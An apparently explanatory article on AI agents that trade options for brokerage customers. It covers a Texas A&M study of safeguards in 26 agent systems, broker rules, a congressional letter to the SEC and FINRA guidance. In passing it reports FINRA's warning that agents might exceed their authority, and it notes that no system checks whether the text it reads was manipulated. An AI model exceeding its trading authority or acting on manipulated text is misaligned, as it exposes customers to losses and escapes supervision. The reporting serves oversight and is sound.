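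The researchers, both at Texas A&M University, searched 765 software projects on GitHub and found 215 that were options agents. They then scored 26 systems in detail:

- all eight interfaces that brokers provided for agents
- two academic systems
- the seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity
- nine less popular projects, chosen to cover different designs.

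Each system was checked for 18 safeguards. A safeguard could be enforced by code outside the model, depend on the model's behaviour, or be missing from the documentation.

| Finding | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Could place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Enforced some limit outside the model before a trade | 10 of those 22 |
| Calculated and enforced a maximum loss before a trade | 4 of those 22 |
| Could trade without a mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
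| Could reach an unlimited loss | 13 of 26, including 6 of the 8 broker interfaces |
| Verified who wrote the text they read, or checked market data against a second source | 0 of 26 |

The broker tastytrade requires a test run before each order, but the same agent runs the test and places the order. The test can catch a difference between the two, but not a bad decision the agent makes both times. The broker also allows uncovered options only in accounts with permission to trade them. Alpaca, another broker, accepts agents' options orders without a confirmation step but rejects uncovered ones.

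Robinhood's documents are inconsistent on options trading. Its support article describes only buying options, while the documentation for its order tool also permits some sales, but not uncovered ones.

The study scored public documents and code, so its figures show what could happen but don't measure how often customers have lost money. A broker might have safeguards that it doesn't document. The open-source figures are also weak evidence about ordinary users, since 129 of the 215 projects appeared in the two weeks around one programming contest and 161 had no stars.

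Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers allow agents to hold only options positions with a limited loss, and that code outside the model calculate and cap that loss before each trade. This is sensible because the cap would work even if nobody noticed manipulated text.

### Many accounts, no published returns

Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, The Information reports. That is about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. Most of those who opened one were experimenting, and some seemed to use the agents more for research than for trading, so agents did much less trading than the number of accounts suggests.

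Robinhood, Coinbase and Public do not appear to have published returns for customers' agents. Each could use its records to calculate a median return, including abandoned accounts, and compare it with the returns of similar customers who trade for themselves. These figures would avoid the bias in stories that owners choose to post.

### What Congress asked the SEC

On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about these products to the SEC (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the SEC required guardrails such as order-size limits, trade approvals and a process for disputes. They also asked when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether similar agents might all make the same trades, as DX Terminal Pro's agents did with FEET.

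The central legal question was whether a broker keeps all its usual duties when a customer uses another company's agent. Those duties include supervising trading and acting in the customer's best interest when recommending an investment.

The lawmakers urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The agency had withdrawn the proposal in June 2025 (Weigand, 2025, *AI Compliance Considerations*). The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July, but as of late August Finder had found no report of a public reply.

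In January, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, had warned that AI agents might exceed their authority and that firms might struggle to reconstruct the agents' decisions. According to Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), firms remain responsible for supervising AI-driven activity under existing rules. But FINRA was describing firms' own use of agents, so it didn't settle who is responsible for an agent that a customer connects.

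The letter was addressed to the SEC, so the companies did not have to answer it. In their terms, they treat the trades as the customer's own decisions. Coinbase offers a separate product, Coinbase Advisor, through a registered investment adviser. The product makes recommendations but needs the user's approval before it acts.

Robinhood's position that it does not control or supervise AI agents is easier to defend for outside agents than for those in its own app. The agreement for employee testers describes the in-app agent as "a first-party experience", in which Robinhood supplies the tools, the interface and the connection to the market, and another company supplies the model. Robinhood therefore provides most of the harness, and for DXRG's agents the harness strongly influenced what they bought. Yet Robinhood's page advertising the in-app agents repeats this position about "these AI agents".
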